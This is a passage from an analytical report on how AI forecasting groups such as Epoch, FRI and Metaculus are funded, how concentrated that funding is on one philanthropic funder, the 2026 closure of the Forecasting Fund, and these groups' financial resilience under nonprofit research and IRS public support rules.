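No tax return yet covers the largest award. Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute* records $10.08 million over three years from February 2025. Adding it to the earlier totals raises the funder's share from 73% to about 88%, if nobody else has given anything since 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists no grants to FRI. FRI thanks Coefficient Giving and other philanthropic funders on its home page, *Advancing the science of forecasting*, but doesn't give amounts. Other donors must exist, since the funder's known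 awards don't account for all of the $8.59 million, but they seem to have paid for a fairly small part of FRI's work.

### Metaculus

Metaculus has the weakest public figures of the four. It is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, so it doesn't file the return that charities must. It has earned money from organisations that sponsor tournaments and commission forecasts, but the amounts aren't public.

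The funder's five known awards to Metaculus total $11.88 million, nearly all of it for the forecasting platform. Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus* dates the latest platform grant to April 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) added $750,000 of Jaan Tallinn's money in 2025. The funder therefore supplied 94% of the $12.63 million in known gifts, which gives a concentration index of 0.89.

Both figures are upper limits, because client income would lower them. But Metaculus would need to have earned more than $11 million from clients since 2019 for the funder's share to fall below half. If clients had, hypothetically, paid $1 million a year for five years, the share would still be 67%.

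Open Philanthropy's published records may also be incomplete. Its page for the 2019 contract says that it typically doesn't publish pages for contractor agreements, so Metaculus could have done other paid work for it that appears in neither list. Metaculus would count that money as client income, even though it came from the same funder.

The funding was also less steady from year to year than the total suggests. Metaculus received platform grants in three successive springs, but no fourth is known for 2025. SFF may well have been Metaculus's largest new donor that year, though Metaculus could still have been spending the earlier grants.

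### Groups with other main payers

The AI Futures Project depends on a different donor, Tallinn. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lists $505,000 for the group in 2024, $1,535,000 in 2025 and $1,305,000 in 2026, a total of about $3.35 million, all from him. In 2025 SFF also promised up to $500,000 more on condition that the group raised money elsewhere. In the 2026 round, Moskovitz contributed to SFF's grants to Epoch and AI Impacts but not to its grant to the AI Futures Project.

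The $3.35 million is probably a large share of the group's income, but the exact share can't be calculated without full accounts. The AI Futures Project may depend on Tallinn as much as Epoch depends on Coefficient Giving. If so, it has much the same problem as Epoch, but with a different funder.

The Swift Centre, a forecasting group that sells its services, is a clearer exception, since it gets most of its income from clients.

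General forecasting sites can also have other backers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gave about $1.6 million in 2022 and 2023 to Manifold Markets, a site where users bet play money on questions of all kinds. Manifold hosts many questions about AI but doesn't specialize in AI.

### Does one funder pay for most AI forecasting?

| Group | Funder's share | Herfindahl index | What is missing |
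|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 96% of listed gifts since 2022; about 72% of all money raised in 2024–25 | 0.91; 0.52–0.56 | Prices of contracts, length of grants, one donor's sum |
| Metaculus | At most 94% since 2019, if the list of awards is complete | At most 0.89 | All client income, any unpublished contracts |
| FRI | 71–88% of donations in 2022–24 | At least 0.51 | Donors' names, accounts after 2024 |
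| AI Impacts | 43% of gifts with a known source | 0.42 | Accounts of its own, small private donors |
| AI Futures Project | Under half; Tallinn gave at least $3.35 million in 2024–26 | Unknown | Full accounts |
| Swift Centre | Under half; clients supply most income | Unknown | Sums paid by each client |

The funder has supplied most of the money at Epoch, and almost certainly at FRI and Metaculus, but not at the other three groups. The common claim that "one funder pays for most dedicated AI forecasting work" therefore fits only half of the groups.

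The funding figures support the claim that AI forecasting groups depend on one funder. Its known awards to Epoch, FRI, Metaculus and AI Impacts total about $78.9 million. Other donors' stated gifts to Epoch, Metaculus, AI Impacts and the AI Futures Project total $8.3 million. The funder therefore gave 90% of the money counted here.

This comparison tends to overstate the funder's share, because the funder publishes its grants and many other payers don't. A stricter estimate adds other possible income: $2.5 million from FRI's other donors, $3.5 million for the unexplained part of Epoch's income in 2024 and 2025, the $500,000 that SFF promised the AI Futures Project, and an assumed $5 million from Metaculus's clients. It also removes Epoch's $22.7 million grant of October 2026, most of which Epoch can't have spent yet. The funder's share is still about 74%.

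FRI and Metaculus could be excluded because they also forecast many things besides AI. Among the three groups in the table that work only on AI and are funded mainly by gifts (Epoch, AI Impacts and the AI Futures Project), the funder has given 87% of the money with a known source, or 78% without the October grant. These percentages largely reflect Epoch's funding, because Epoch is much larger than the other two. If Epoch is also excluded, on the view that it is a data provider, the two remaining groups are small, and SFF and Tallinn are at least as important to them as the funder is.

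The word "work" is harder to defend, because a group's budget doesn't show how much work it does. The AI Futures Project produced one of the most widely read AI forecasts on a small fraction of Epoch's budget. AI companies, banks and government departments also make forecasts for their own use, and outsiders don't know how much they spend on them. The evidence supports the narrower claim that one funder has supplied most of the donated money behind the best-known public forecasts and data on AI progress, probably between three-quarters and nine-tenths.

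## Why did the funder close its Forecasting Fund, and what followed?

In the winter of 2025–26, the Forecasting Fund was looking for new projects. According to Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, the fund planned to award $8–10 million for work on AI that makes forecasts or helps people reason. Most grants would have been between $100,000 and $1 million and lasted six months to two years. At half a million dollars each, the money would have paid for sixteen to twenty projects.

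Applicants could propose programs that answer forecasting questions, set out the reasoning behind a probability, or break a vague question into smaller ones that people can later check. The fund also wanted fact-checking tools, and tests of whether AI models accurately estimate how reliable their answers are. Its staff expected AI to match or outdo the best superforecasters soon, which would make good forecasts much cheaper. They favoured applicants who could show that people who make important decisions wanted their product.

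Applications to the fund closed on 6 February 2026. On 25 February Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding the fund down. It would still assess the proposals, but expected to fund fewer than it had planned. It had told applicants to allow six to eight weeks for an answer, so many were probably still waiting at the time of the announcement. The fund became inactive on 30 March, a little over two years after forecasting became an official focus area.

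Coefficient Giving still makes what it calls "key forecasting grants" through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. It doesn't define "key". Groups that forecast AI progress can turn to that fund, but groups that make general forecasting software or run tournaments on elections and wars now have to persuade grantmakers who mainly fund other work.

### No published reason

Coefficient Giving gave no reason in either notice. Berger's annual letter came out on 12 March, two weeks after the first notice, and did not mention the closure. Tereick, who led the fund, does not appear to have explained it in public either.

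A general shortage of money seems an unlikely reason for the closure. In the letter, Coefficient Giving reported that nearly every fund had a higher budget for 2026. Later in the year, its call for proposals on careers attracted more good applications than expected, and it funded far more of them than planned, awarding about $13 million to 28 organisations. Berger did describe grantmakers' time as scarce but didn't connect that with forecasting.

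Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who writes a newsletter about the field, covered the closure in April. Sempere (2026), in *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme*, kept that part for paying subscribers. In the free part he wrote that he felt "a bit more free to speak now", because a grant related to the newsletter would not be renewed. He evidently thought the grant had held him back a little. It had not kept him quiet altogether, though. In Sempere's *Feedback loops for forecasting funding, builders' programs, corporate forecasting* (2025), published the previous December, he complained that applicants for philanthropic money could wait months for a decision, and that grantmakers hadn't really written a strategy piece to explain their thinking. (Tereick's launch announcement had at least listed the programme's aims.)

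### Had forecasting earned its money?

After the closure, people argued on the EA Forum in the spring about whether forecasting had been worth paying for. In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, Marcus Abramovitch (2026) estimated that effective altruists had spent close to $100 million on it, and he saw no tangible result. He was almost certainly the Manifold forecaster who compared forecasting to a card game when the programme launched. He had kept the essay in draft for three years and published it after the fund closed, so it can't have caused the closure.

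He thought forecasting's supporters had started with a tool and then looked for problems to use it on, as blockchain's promoters had. He accepted that a donor may sensibly back long shots, but only if the donor stops paying for the ones that fail. He knew of hardly any case in which a forecast had led to a demonstrably better decision, whereas malaria charities can point to lives saved and animal welfare campaigners can count hens that no longer live in cages. He suspected that forecasting kept its funding because effective altruists enjoy it as a game in which they get to be right when others are wrong, and because it feels like useful work.

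The $100 million is hard to confirm. Abramovitch said he added up totals from the funder's spreadsheets, but he didn't publish his calculation. The grants and contracts already described for FRI, Metaculus, Tetlock's earlier research, Good Judgment Inc. and Manifold, plus two to the software group Sage, come to roughly $36 million. Adding the funder's gifts to Epoch through 2025 brings the total to about $57 million, although Abramovitch didn't name Epoch. Smaller grants could account for some of the difference. He also mistakenly included at least one group, the Swift Centre, whose representative replied that it had never received millions in funding. Abramovitch accepted the correction. Still, $36 million is enough to make his question about results fair.

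FRI's chief executive, who founded the institute with Tetlock and others, replied that FRI had informed AI companies' policies on which safeguards more capable models need, and had advised senior American national security officials. It had also presented to the Congressional Budget Office and the British government's technology department. The *International AI Safety Report*, which is written for policymakers, cites FRI's research, as do *The New York Times* and *The Economist*.

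Most of the stronger examples are confidential. FRI shares the details mainly with its funders and lets them judge the work's value. That is understandable when the client is a security agency, but it means the people best placed to check FRI's claims already fund it, and an outsider such as Abramovitch has to trust the institute. Citations are public, but they show only that people read the research, not that it changed their decisions.

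Outsiders can partly check one case in which a forecasting project seems to have influenced a decision. Forecasters in FRI's 2022 tournament expected AI systems to master most existing tests within a few years. They also found that progress on those tests did little to settle their disagreements about AI's effects. The funder told FRI that these findings had helped prompt a call for proposals for better tests, and its public write-up of the call cites the tournament. But this funder was FRI's own main funder, and it also commissioned research from FRI to guide its grants. The case is decent evidence that forecasts are useful to the funder, but weak evidence that they are useful to governments.

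The chief executive also conceded that superforecasters and typical experts had often underestimated AI progress, and that FRI had not yet worked out which experts people should trust instead. Few of the experts FRI consulted expected changes as large as those AI company leaders talk about, so it was hard to test the two outlooks against each other. The chief executive was unsure whether the research would be useful enough.

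A government that had relied on those forecasts would have expected slower progress than actually occurred. But FRI recorded the forecasts in advance and then published the errors; without that record, people could dispute who had expected what. Berger drew on the results in his letter, noting that experts had recently predicted the pace of progress better than superforecasters, which is useful for a funder deciding whose judgement to rely on.

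Several people in the thread partly agreed with the critics. The Swift Centre's representative said that forecasting had probably received too much money, and that most of it had wrongly gone to platforms and research. The representative thought a few hundred thousand dollars would be enough to maintain core platforms like Metaculus, and that the rest should go to people who work directly with institutions, as the Swift Centre was doing with a British minister's team. The Swift Centre sells this kind of work, so it has a financial interest in this view, and the details of its work are confidential.

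An employee of Founders Pledge, a grantmaker that had recently funded forecasting work, distinguished four kinds of forecasting project. Some try to make forecasts more precise, some spread the habit of forecasting through new platforms, some build forecasting into influential institutions, and some produce free forecasts that other people find useful. The employee, also a superforecaster, saw little point in paying for more precision, arguing that no important institution would act differently on a 65% forecast than on a 63% one.

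Building forecasting into institutions looked better. The employee had investigated a grant to start a forecasting practice at an international security think tank. Almost everyone interviewed saw the main benefit as making people ask clear questions and find out exactly where they disagreed, and regarded good forecasts as nearly a by-product. If so, accuracy scores leave out much of what such a grant pays for. Poor accuracy is then a weaker reason to dismiss the work, but the work's value is also harder to show with numbers.

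Abramovitch's own cheap alternative was to ask three smart people what they think. A researcher in economics answered that this was itself a kind of forecasting, and that forecasting research shows how to do it well. In the researcher's own work, averaging people's predictions reduced the mean squared error (the average of the squared gaps between prediction and outcome) by about 60%, and as few as five forecasts gave much of that benefit. If five well-chosen people provide most of the gain in accuracy, a public platform with thousands of users needs some other benefit to justify its cost, such as covering many questions at once.

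Platforms had the least evidence in their favor of anything discussed in the thread. One user wrote questions on Metaculus out of curiosity but rarely learned much from the answers, because too few people forecast on them. When Metaculus rebuilt its website, it said the best approaches were uncertain and promised quick experiments with readers and decision-makers.

Abramovitch's argument is weaker for research on AI timelines. Another forecaster in the thread asked why *AI 2027* and Cotra's report on biological anchors didn't count as results, since both had plainly changed what people talked about and did. Career advisers now use timelines when they tell people what to work on. Whether this influence has been good depends largely on whether the forecasts were right, and for most of them it's too early to know.

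### What happened to the grantees

FRI did not immediately lose funding. Its three-year award from February 2025 averages about $3.4 million a year, well above what it spent in 2024. It still runs ForecastBench, its test of how well AI models forecast. In July 2026 it announced that AI systems had probably matched skilled human forecasters on that test (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*).

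Metaculus is harder to judge, because its last known platform grant dates from April 2024, nearly two years before the fund closed. If that list is complete, the large platform grants stopped while the fund still had plenty of money. The site remains active. It is running a forecasting contest from August until the end of the year with $5,000 in prizes, and it offers paid tournaments, private forecasting sites and the services of professional forecasters (Metaculus, 2026). It also still tests AI systems against people, and *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) found the professionals slightly ahead in its spring tournament. It isn't clear who now pays most of Metaculus's staff.

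Sage received two grants of $550,000 from the funder before the closure. One paid for forecasting tools such as Fatebook and Quantified Intuitions, and Open Philanthropy listed it under forecasting. The other was for *AI Digest*, a website that explains what AI systems can do. If Sage applies again, the website would fit easily into a programme on advanced AI, but the forecasting tools would not unless the AI grantmakers decide they need them. It is unclear what Sage has received since March.

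Smaller and newer projects probably lost the most. A commenter under Abramovitch's essay put the fund's 2025 grants at $15.9 million. If that includes all of FRI's award, the other recipients shared less than $6 million. The call for proposals, which Coefficient Giving cut short, would have offered more than that, in amounts that suit small teams. It was also a way to reach new people. Another commenter, who worked as a forecaster for the Swift Centre, complained that the funder had often ignored people with unusual ideas and given a bit more to established groups. The 2025 figures fit that complaint.

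The closure is not the only reason projects have stopped since. QURI, the small nonprofit behind the forecasting language Squiggle, has ended new development. Its founder had struggled to raise money, but was also worried about how soon powerful AI might arrive, and left for an AI safety job at Google DeepMind. QURI has enough money to maintain its main tools for at least four years.

Meanwhile, the call's main prediction came true. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that by November AI systems equalled or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary forecasting questions. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, credits specialised systems from start-ups such as FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen, and puts general models like ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind. Some of these systems make money directly. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander,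 2026), one founder reports turning $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a site for betting on future events.

That success supports the critics' argument, made since 2024, that people would pay for forecasts if they were any good. It also suggests that philanthropists may not have needed to pay for more accurate AI forecasters, though the start-ups could measure themselves against free public tests from FRI and Metaculus. But betting sites reward forecasts on questions that will be settled soon, which leaves out long-range questions about AI. Ordinary questions also don't cover everything policymakers need. Alexander lists conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would change the chance of a market crash, among the remaining challenges, and FRI's chief executive had called this type the most helpful to decision-makers.

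### Which forecasting the funder still pays for

In October 2026, about six months after closing the fund, Coefficient Giving gave Epoch $22.7 million, more than the Forecasting Fund reportedly gave out in all of 2025. The funder also spent heavily elsewhere in AI. Kairos, which helps people enter the field of AI safety, announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years' work.

Epoch's databases and indexes describe what AI systems can do now, so a grantmaker can use them immediately and check them against other measurements. Berger's letter used Epoch's capabilities index this way, alongside estimates from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. A forecasting platform is less directly useful to a funder because its value depends on other people asking good questions and then acting on the answers.

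The funder also still wants forecasts for its own use. Davidson, Cotra and Carlsmith, its in-house AI analysts, all left in 2025, and Coefficient Giving called rebuilding an AI research team a potential priority for 2026. Berger wanted people who could use outside research on AI's future to plan grants. These choices suggest that the funder values forecasting mainly as a guide to decisions about AI, and has become less willing to support it as a cause in its own right.

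The October grant makes the contrast between Epoch and the others look sharper than it is. Epoch's previous large grant was eighteen months old by then, so Epoch was probably due for another, while FRI was only halfway through its three-year grant. Coefficient Giving may also have made forecasting grants through other funds that attracted less attention. Abramovitch, who welcomed the fund's closure, still expected Coefficient Giving to spend at least $5 million a year on forecasting in 2026 and 2027.

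FRI will be a better test when its award runs out in early 2028. Its chief executive argued in the forum debate that people should compare the institute with Epoch and policy think tanks rather than betting sites. FRI may soon have to make the same case to the funder's AI grantmakers, who will weigh its forecasts against safety research and everything else they could fund.

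## Can a forecasting group survive the loss of its main donor?

If Coefficient Giving doesn't renew FRI's award in 2028, FRI will lose most of its income at once. Because hardly any forecasting group has experienced such a loss yet, much of the evidence about what would happen comes from other kinds of charity.

### Research on other charities

Most research starts from resource dependence theory. In *The External Control of Organizations*, Pfeffer and Salancik (1978) argued that an organisation's behaviour depends heavily on outside constraints, especially on who controls the resources it needs. According to AcaWiki's summary of the book, dependence varies with how important a resource is, how few people control it, and how freely they can decide who gets it. Epoch is highly dependent by all three measures, because its grants pay salaries, nearly all of them come from one grantmaker, and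 nothing obliges that grantmaker to renew them. A hospital may get a similar share of its income from public insurance and still be safer, because the law specifies which treatments the insurer must cover.

Scott and Davis's textbook, drawing on Pfeffer and Salancik, describes two defences. An organisation can grow, which gives it some slack and more time to notice a threat and adapt, or it can keep alternatives open. Epoch has grown mostly on its main donor's money, so its larger payroll makes that donor harder to replace.

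Carroll and Stater (2009), in *Revenue Diversification in Nonprofit Organizations*, used the tax returns of almost 300,000 American nonprofits from 1991 to 2003 to test whether those with several kinds of income had steadier revenue. They measured how far each organisation's revenue was each year from the amount predicted by its usual level and the general trend. Revenue was steadier at organisations that spread their income more evenly across earnings, investments and contributions, and less steady at those that relied mainly on contributions. Size mattered more than diversification, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Put at Least One Egg in Another Basket*. The same article quotes William Foster of Bridgespan, a consultancy for nonprofits, who read the study as showing that the first 5 or 10% of diversification helps most.

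A later study used the same measure of volatility and did not find the effect. Chikoto, Ling and Neely (2016), in *The Adoption and Use of the Hirschman–Herfindahl Index in Nonprofit Research*, looked at 103,701 nonprofits in 2003. They turned the Herfindahl index, H, into a diversification score:

D = (1 − H) ÷ ((n − 1) ÷ n)

Here n is the number of income types on the tax form, up to thirteen. The score ranges from 0 for a charity with one type of income to 1 for a charity with equal amounts of every type. Across the full sample, the score had no significant relationship with volatility. Among charities that got most of their income from fees and dues, a score of 1 was associated with about 20% more volatility than a score of 0.

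They did find that more diversified charities grew more slowly. Going from 0 to 1 on the diversification scale went with revenue growth about 7 percentage points lower over five years, and 16 points lower among charities that relied on donations. The median charity grew by 25% in that time. Few charities would move from one end of the scale to the other, though. The average score was 0.35, and a donation-funded charity that diversified from 0 to that level would grow 5 to 6 points less over five years, or about one point a year. The full statistical model also explained only 3% of the differences in growth, so a charity's mix of income is a poor guide to how fast it will grow.

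Bridgespan's consultants had already linked concentrated income to growth, using a smaller sample. Foster and Perreault's *How Nonprofits Get Really Big* (2007) identified 144 American nonprofits founded since 1970 that had reached $50 million in yearly revenue, with solid financial data for 110 of them. Roughly 90% of the 110 had one dominant type of funding, which on average supplied just over 90% of their money. Chikoto and Neely's *Building Nonprofit Financial Capacity* (2014) also found that concentrated income went with faster growth, in a much wider set of tax returns from 1998 to 2003. Foster and Perreault studied only organisations that had succeeded, so their sample leaves out any charity that relied on one type of income and closed.

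These results offer little reassurance for Epoch or FRI, because nearly all of this research counts types of income, not payers. A charity funded by one foundation and a charity funded by ten thousand small donors can both score 0 for diversification, since both get their money from donations. Foster and Perreault found that the large nonprofits they interviewed mostly relied on one type of funding, but "they did not rely on a single payer". Population Services International, a health charity, once got more than 90% of its $4 million in revenue from the American government's aid agency. By the time its revenue passed $200 million, it still depended on governments, but it had added those of Germany, Britain and the Netherlands, as well as the United Nations.

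Forecasting groups are also unusual among charities in depending so heavily on one philanthropic funder. Foundations were the main source of money for only two of the large nonprofits in the 2007 study. When Bridgespan repeated the study for the *Stanford Social Innovation Review* in 2024, large gifts from foundations and individuals were the main source for 33 of 269 nonprofits. Bridgespan warned that such organisations may be financially vulnerable without multi-year commitments. Only 1% of the nonprofits covered by Candid's *Diversifying revenue sources where nonprofits find funding* reported relying solely on foundation grants.

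The volatility measure can overstate the risk to a group funded by multi-year grants. FRI seems to have recorded most of a three-year grant in 2022, so its measured revenue fell sharply in 2023 even though it was spending the grant as planned. It was probably safer than a charity that had to raise the same modest sum every year.

Studies disagree about whether having several sources of income improves a charity's financial health. ChiaKo Hung and Mark Hager combined them in a meta-analysis, published in 2019, and then explained the results to charity managers in a Nonprofit Quarterly article, *Is Diversification of Revenue Good for Nonprofit Financial Health*. They called the findings messy and conflicting, partly because researchers had used "financial health" to mean anything from revenue growth to survival. They thought the arguments on each side were about even. A second source of income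 gives a charity something to fall back on and more freedom, but it takes staff time, needs new skills and can discourage existing donors who think the charity no longer needs them.

Diversifying income may also help charities least when they most need it. Choi (2025), in *How Does Nonprofit Revenue Diversification Affect Revenue Volatility*, followed American nonprofits from 2004 to 2012. Diversified organisations had steadier revenue in normal years, but the benefit faded in the recession, when several sources of income fell together. Government grants and fees for services steadied revenue, while investment income made it more volatile.

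The closest comparison to a forecasting group losing its funder is probably what happened to think tanks after USAID, the American aid agency, cancelled most of its programmes in 2025. *When donors leave* (2025), a survey by On Think Tanks, found that 73% of think tanks reported little or no effect, 13% a moderate effect and 14% a large one. Neither size nor budget made a significant difference. Think tanks that relied heavily on one donor reported more harm, but the difference could have been due to chance. Subject mattered more. Think tanks working on gender, governance, justice and security were hit hardest, while those working on technology were affected much less.

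Those figures are weaker evidence about losing a main donor than they seem. Many of the 73% may have had little USAID money to lose, and a think tank's largest donor could have been someone else, in which case heavy dependence on that donor would not have hurt it that year. Think tanks that had already closed presumably did not answer.

When a forecasting group loses its main donor, its prospects depend on whether anyone else wants to fund the same subject. More donors are probably interested in AI data than in general forecasting platforms. Replacement money can also be harder to use. On Think Tanks describes this problem in India, where foreign donors sometimes gave think tanks more than half their budgets as core (general) support, while Indian donors typically cap core support at 10% or less. A forecasting group could likewise replace a general support grant with project grants of the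 same total value and still be unable to pay for its database.

### AI Impacts

AI Impacts is the clearest case of a forecasting group running short of money. In 2022 it received at least $1.16 million from SFF, Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund. It had used earlier funding to hire more researchers and run a summer internship. In its newsletter for January to March 2023, AI Impacts (2023) listed around twenty reports and posts by six researchers, on subjects including antibiotic resistance, public opinion about AI, the global supply of graphics chips and the limits chaos theory puts on prediction. It asked in the same newsletter for money to get through the rest of the year.

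Three months later, the next newsletter from AI Impacts (2023) listed five researchers and several projects in progress, including case studies of medical ethics boards and voluntary environmental standards. The group was now seeking funding for both 2023 and 2024, so halfway through 2023 it still had not raised enough for that year.

AI Impacts did receive some money from Open Philanthropy and SFF. If half of Open Philanthropy's two-year grant went to the first year, the group had about $650,000 in new general support for that year, a little over half of what it had received in 2022. The real drop may have been smaller, since grants rarely line up with a group's budget years. Open Philanthropy also made a separate grant for the survey of AI researchers, which AI Impacts could not spend on the environmental case study.

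AI Impacts' donation page now states that new work is done at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit that already received its donations. This suggests that the separate research team of 2023 no longer exists. AI Impacts does not appear to have said publicly who left, when, or whether money was the reason. Lack of funding is a likely cause, since the group had made two funding appeals in a row, but researchers also leave small groups for better jobs, and AI safety organisations were hiring in 2023.

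If money was the cause, the case suggests that a second donor is not enough protection. AI Impacts had two main donors that gave roughly equal amounts, and neither withdrew. Open Philanthropy gave it more in 2023 than in all previous years combined. But the group had expanded in a year when donations were unusually high, and the Future Fund, which supplied over a fifth of that year's known funding, no longer existed.

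AI Impacts has survived in a reduced form. SFF gave it another grant in 2026, and people still quote its surveys. It seems to have lost most of its wider research, which no donor had specifically funded.

### When a donor's money or interest runs out

The FTX collapse is known to have done fairly little damage to forecasting projects. The Future Fund was less than a year old and had not yet paid out much of what it had offered forecasters, including its large AI prizes. Sempere spent time in the Bahamas on an FTX fellowship and did "a bunch of work for the FTX Foundation", which went to waste when the foundation vanished. When a donor goes bankrupt, rather than just declining to renew a grant, the bankruptcy administrators may also ask grantees to return past gifts.

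Sempere recovered by setting up a consultancy to sell forecasts. He describes it as very profitable, and used the profits to start Sentinel, a team that watches for large-scale risks. His example is encouraging for a single forecaster with low costs, but a group with twenty salaries to pay would quickly need many more clients.

When the collapse came, Open Philanthropy's donors had also become poorer. Much of Moskovitz's wealth was in Asana and Facebook's parent company, Meta, and shares in both fell steeply in 2022. That November, Open Philanthropy paused most new grants in the part of its work that included AI risk, and it applied a stricter standard when it resumed early in 2023. Groups that had hoped for Future Fund money were therefore turning to Open Philanthropy just after its grants had become harder to get.

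The pause did not hurt every group. Open Philanthropy recommended FRI's first large grants during the pause, in December 2022, and gave Epoch $6.9 million the following April. A higher bar for funding mostly affects applicants the funder was already unsure about, such as new groups and those whose work it finds merely interesting.

In 2024 the donors' preferences changed rather than their wealth. Good Ventures decided to leave several small areas that together made up less than 5% of its yearly giving, and to stop expanding into new causes by default. The areas it would not fund included research on whether AI systems could have moral status. Moskovitz explained that besides money, each unusual grant used up attention, energy and political influence, which he had less of to spare. Open Philanthropy apologised to the affected groups for the surprise and acknowledged that relying so heavily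 on one funder was a structural risk for the fields it supported.

By October 2025 Good Ventures was willing to fund research on the moral status of AI again. A group in that area with eighteen months of savings could have waited for that, while one with six months would probably have closed. The quality of their research would have had little to do with either outcome. The Forecasting Fund's closure in 2026 was similar in that respect, since the funder never published a judgement that particular grantees had failed.

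### The public support test

Relying on one main donor can put an American charity's tax status at risk even while the donor keeps paying. Tax law distinguishes public charities, which get their money from a range of sources, from private foundations, which usually get it from one family or company. If a public charity fails to show enough public support, the IRS may reclassify it as a private foundation. The Tax Adviser's *Public support for not-for-profits* warns that reclassification can put donors off and brings rules that are often stricter and more expensive to follow.

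The usual version of the test works like this:

1. Add up the charity's support over five years, ending with the year in question. Gifts, grants and investment income count towards the total, but fees for the charity's normal work do not.
2. Calculate 2% of that total.
3. Count each private donor's gifts up to the 2% limit and ignore the rest. As Public Counsel's *Public Support Test 2020* (2025) explains, the limit applies to individuals, companies and private foundations, but generally not to government bodies or public charities, whose grants count in full.
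4. Divide the counted amount by total support. A charity passes if the result is at least one third.

A charity that gets between 10% and one third of its support from the public can still qualify as a public charity by showing other evidence, which the IRS calls "facts and circumstances". It might point to a serious effort to raise money from the public, a board that represents more than its donors, or a service that anyone can use, which would presumably include a free public database.

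Suppose a charity receives $20 million over five years. One donor gives $19 million, or 95%, and a hundred people give $10,000 each. The 2% limit is $400,000, so the small gifts all count in full. The result depends on which legal entity sends the main donor's money.

| Route of the $19 million | Counted as public support | Share of the total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from a private foundation | $0.4 million + $1 million | 7% | Fails |
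| Half from a private foundation, half from a public charity | $0.4 million + $9.5 million + $1 million | 54.5% | Passes |
| All from a public charity | $19 million + $1 million | 100% | Passes |

In every row, the same grantmaker could have chosen the charity and decided the amount, and the charity would lose $19 million if that grantmaker left. A charity can therefore pass the test easily without being any safer. Money that a donor has earmarked for a particular recipient is an exception, because it counts as the original donor's gift even if it passes through a public charity.

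When one private foundation gives a fraction s of a charity's money and everyone else gives small amounts, the public share is (1 − s) + 0.02. That share reaches one third only if the foundation gives less than about 69% of the money, and 10% only if the foundation gives no more than 92%.

Only Epoch and FRI face this problem directly. Metaculus is a company, and AI Impacts receives its gifts through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has to pass the test itself.

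The Good Ventures Foundation, a private foundation, has provided at least some of FRI's money. On FRI's 2024 return, roughly $5.95 million of its $8.7 million in support was above the 2% limit, which leaves a public share of about 30%, slightly below one third. FRI's public status is not yet at risk, because a new charity normally keeps that status for its first five years regardless of who funds it. If 2022 was FRI's first tax year, the public support test starts to matter in 2027.

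The five-year period from 2023 to 2027 will exclude the 2022 donations and include the $10.08 million award from 2025. Without other new gifts, FRI's total for that period would be $13.3 million. If the Good Ventures Foundation paid the whole award, the public share would be at most 26%, even if we generously assume that other donors gave everything FRI received in 2023 and 2024. To reach one third, FRI would need roughly $1.4 million more from small donors, governments or public charities. Otherwise, it could make its case with other evidence.

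Epoch's position is less clear, because public records don't show which of the funder's legal bodies paid its grants. In 2025 and 2026 the funder gave $34.6 million of the $36.7 million in gifts that Epoch lists. Epoch would pass comfortably if a public charity paid that money, but if a private foundation paid all of it, Epoch's public share would be about 7.5%, too low even for the 10% rule. Epoch's independent nonprofit dates from 2024, so which body paid shouldn't matter until about 2029.

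Charities have a few other ways to keep their public status. The IRS can leave out an "unusual grant", meaning one that is exceptionally large and unexpected and would otherwise cost the charity its status, but a grant from Epoch's regular funder would be hard to describe as unexpected. A second test, described in the IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements*, lets a charity count income from its normal activities along with gifts. That could suit a group with many clients, but gifts from a very large private donor don't count towards it. According to the IRS's *Implementation of Form 990* (2011), a charity that passes one year is also covered for the next, so it risks losing its status only if it fails two years running.

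A large grant stays in the calculation for five years, so losing the main donor does not fix the problem immediately. Epoch's October 2026 grant would still count in 2030, possibly long after Epoch had spent it.

### Reserves, long grants and notice

A group's runway is the time it can keep operating on the money it already holds:

Runway in months = reserves ÷ (monthly spending − monthly income from other sources)

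Epoch AI doesn't publish the size of its reserves, but its fundraising and spending figures allow an estimate. In 2025 it raised $10.3 million and spent $5 million, which left $5.3 million. Epoch reported that its spending was up 70% from 2024, so it must have spent about $2.9 million of the roughly $7.4 million it raised that year, leaving another $4.4 million. If spending grows by 70% again, it will reach $8.5 million in 2026.

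The table shows how long each sum would last if no other money came in.

| Money available | At $5 million a year | At $8.5 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus from 2025 ($5.3 million) | 13 months | 7 months |
| Surpluses from 2024 and 2025 ($9.7 million) | 23 months | 14 months |
| October 2026 grant ($22.7 million) | 54 months | 32 months |

These figures are rough because some of the money "raised" may have been promised for later years or tied to particular projects, and Epoch may have had savings from before 2024. If Epoch's spending kept rising by 70% a year after 2026, the October grant would last only about 16 months from the start of 2027.

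Epoch could also shrink to fit its other income. Without the funder it would have raised about $1.7 million in 2025, roughly a third of what it spent. Its total spending came to about $240,000 per full-time employee, so $1.7 million would pay for around seven of its 21 full-time staff. They could probably maintain the main databases, but could hardly produce the hundred or so outputs Epoch published that year. If the other income continued, the 2025 surplus alone would last 19 months at 2025 spending levels instead of 13, and cutting back early would make the reserves last longer.

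Charities can find it hard to save. Many of the leaders Foster and Perreault interviewed had felt "deeply, even morally, uncomfortable" about setting money aside when there were so many problems to spend it on. Donors can also see a full bank account as a reason to give elsewhere. Choi still advises all nonprofits to hold reserves, because diversifying their income helped them so little in the recession. Where Epoch keeps its money also matters, because it holds some in shares of chip and AI companies, which could lose value in the same slump that makes a technology donor cut back.

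A long grant protects a group in much the same way as a reserve. When the Forecasting Fund closed in March 2026, FRI still had about 22 months left on its three-year award, which gave it time to plan its research and look for other donors. AI Impacts, by contrast, was still trying to fund 2023 in the middle of that year. But a long grant's protection shrinks every month, and a group is most exposed just before each renewal. Two overlapping grants that end in different years would leave less of the budget at stake in any one decision.

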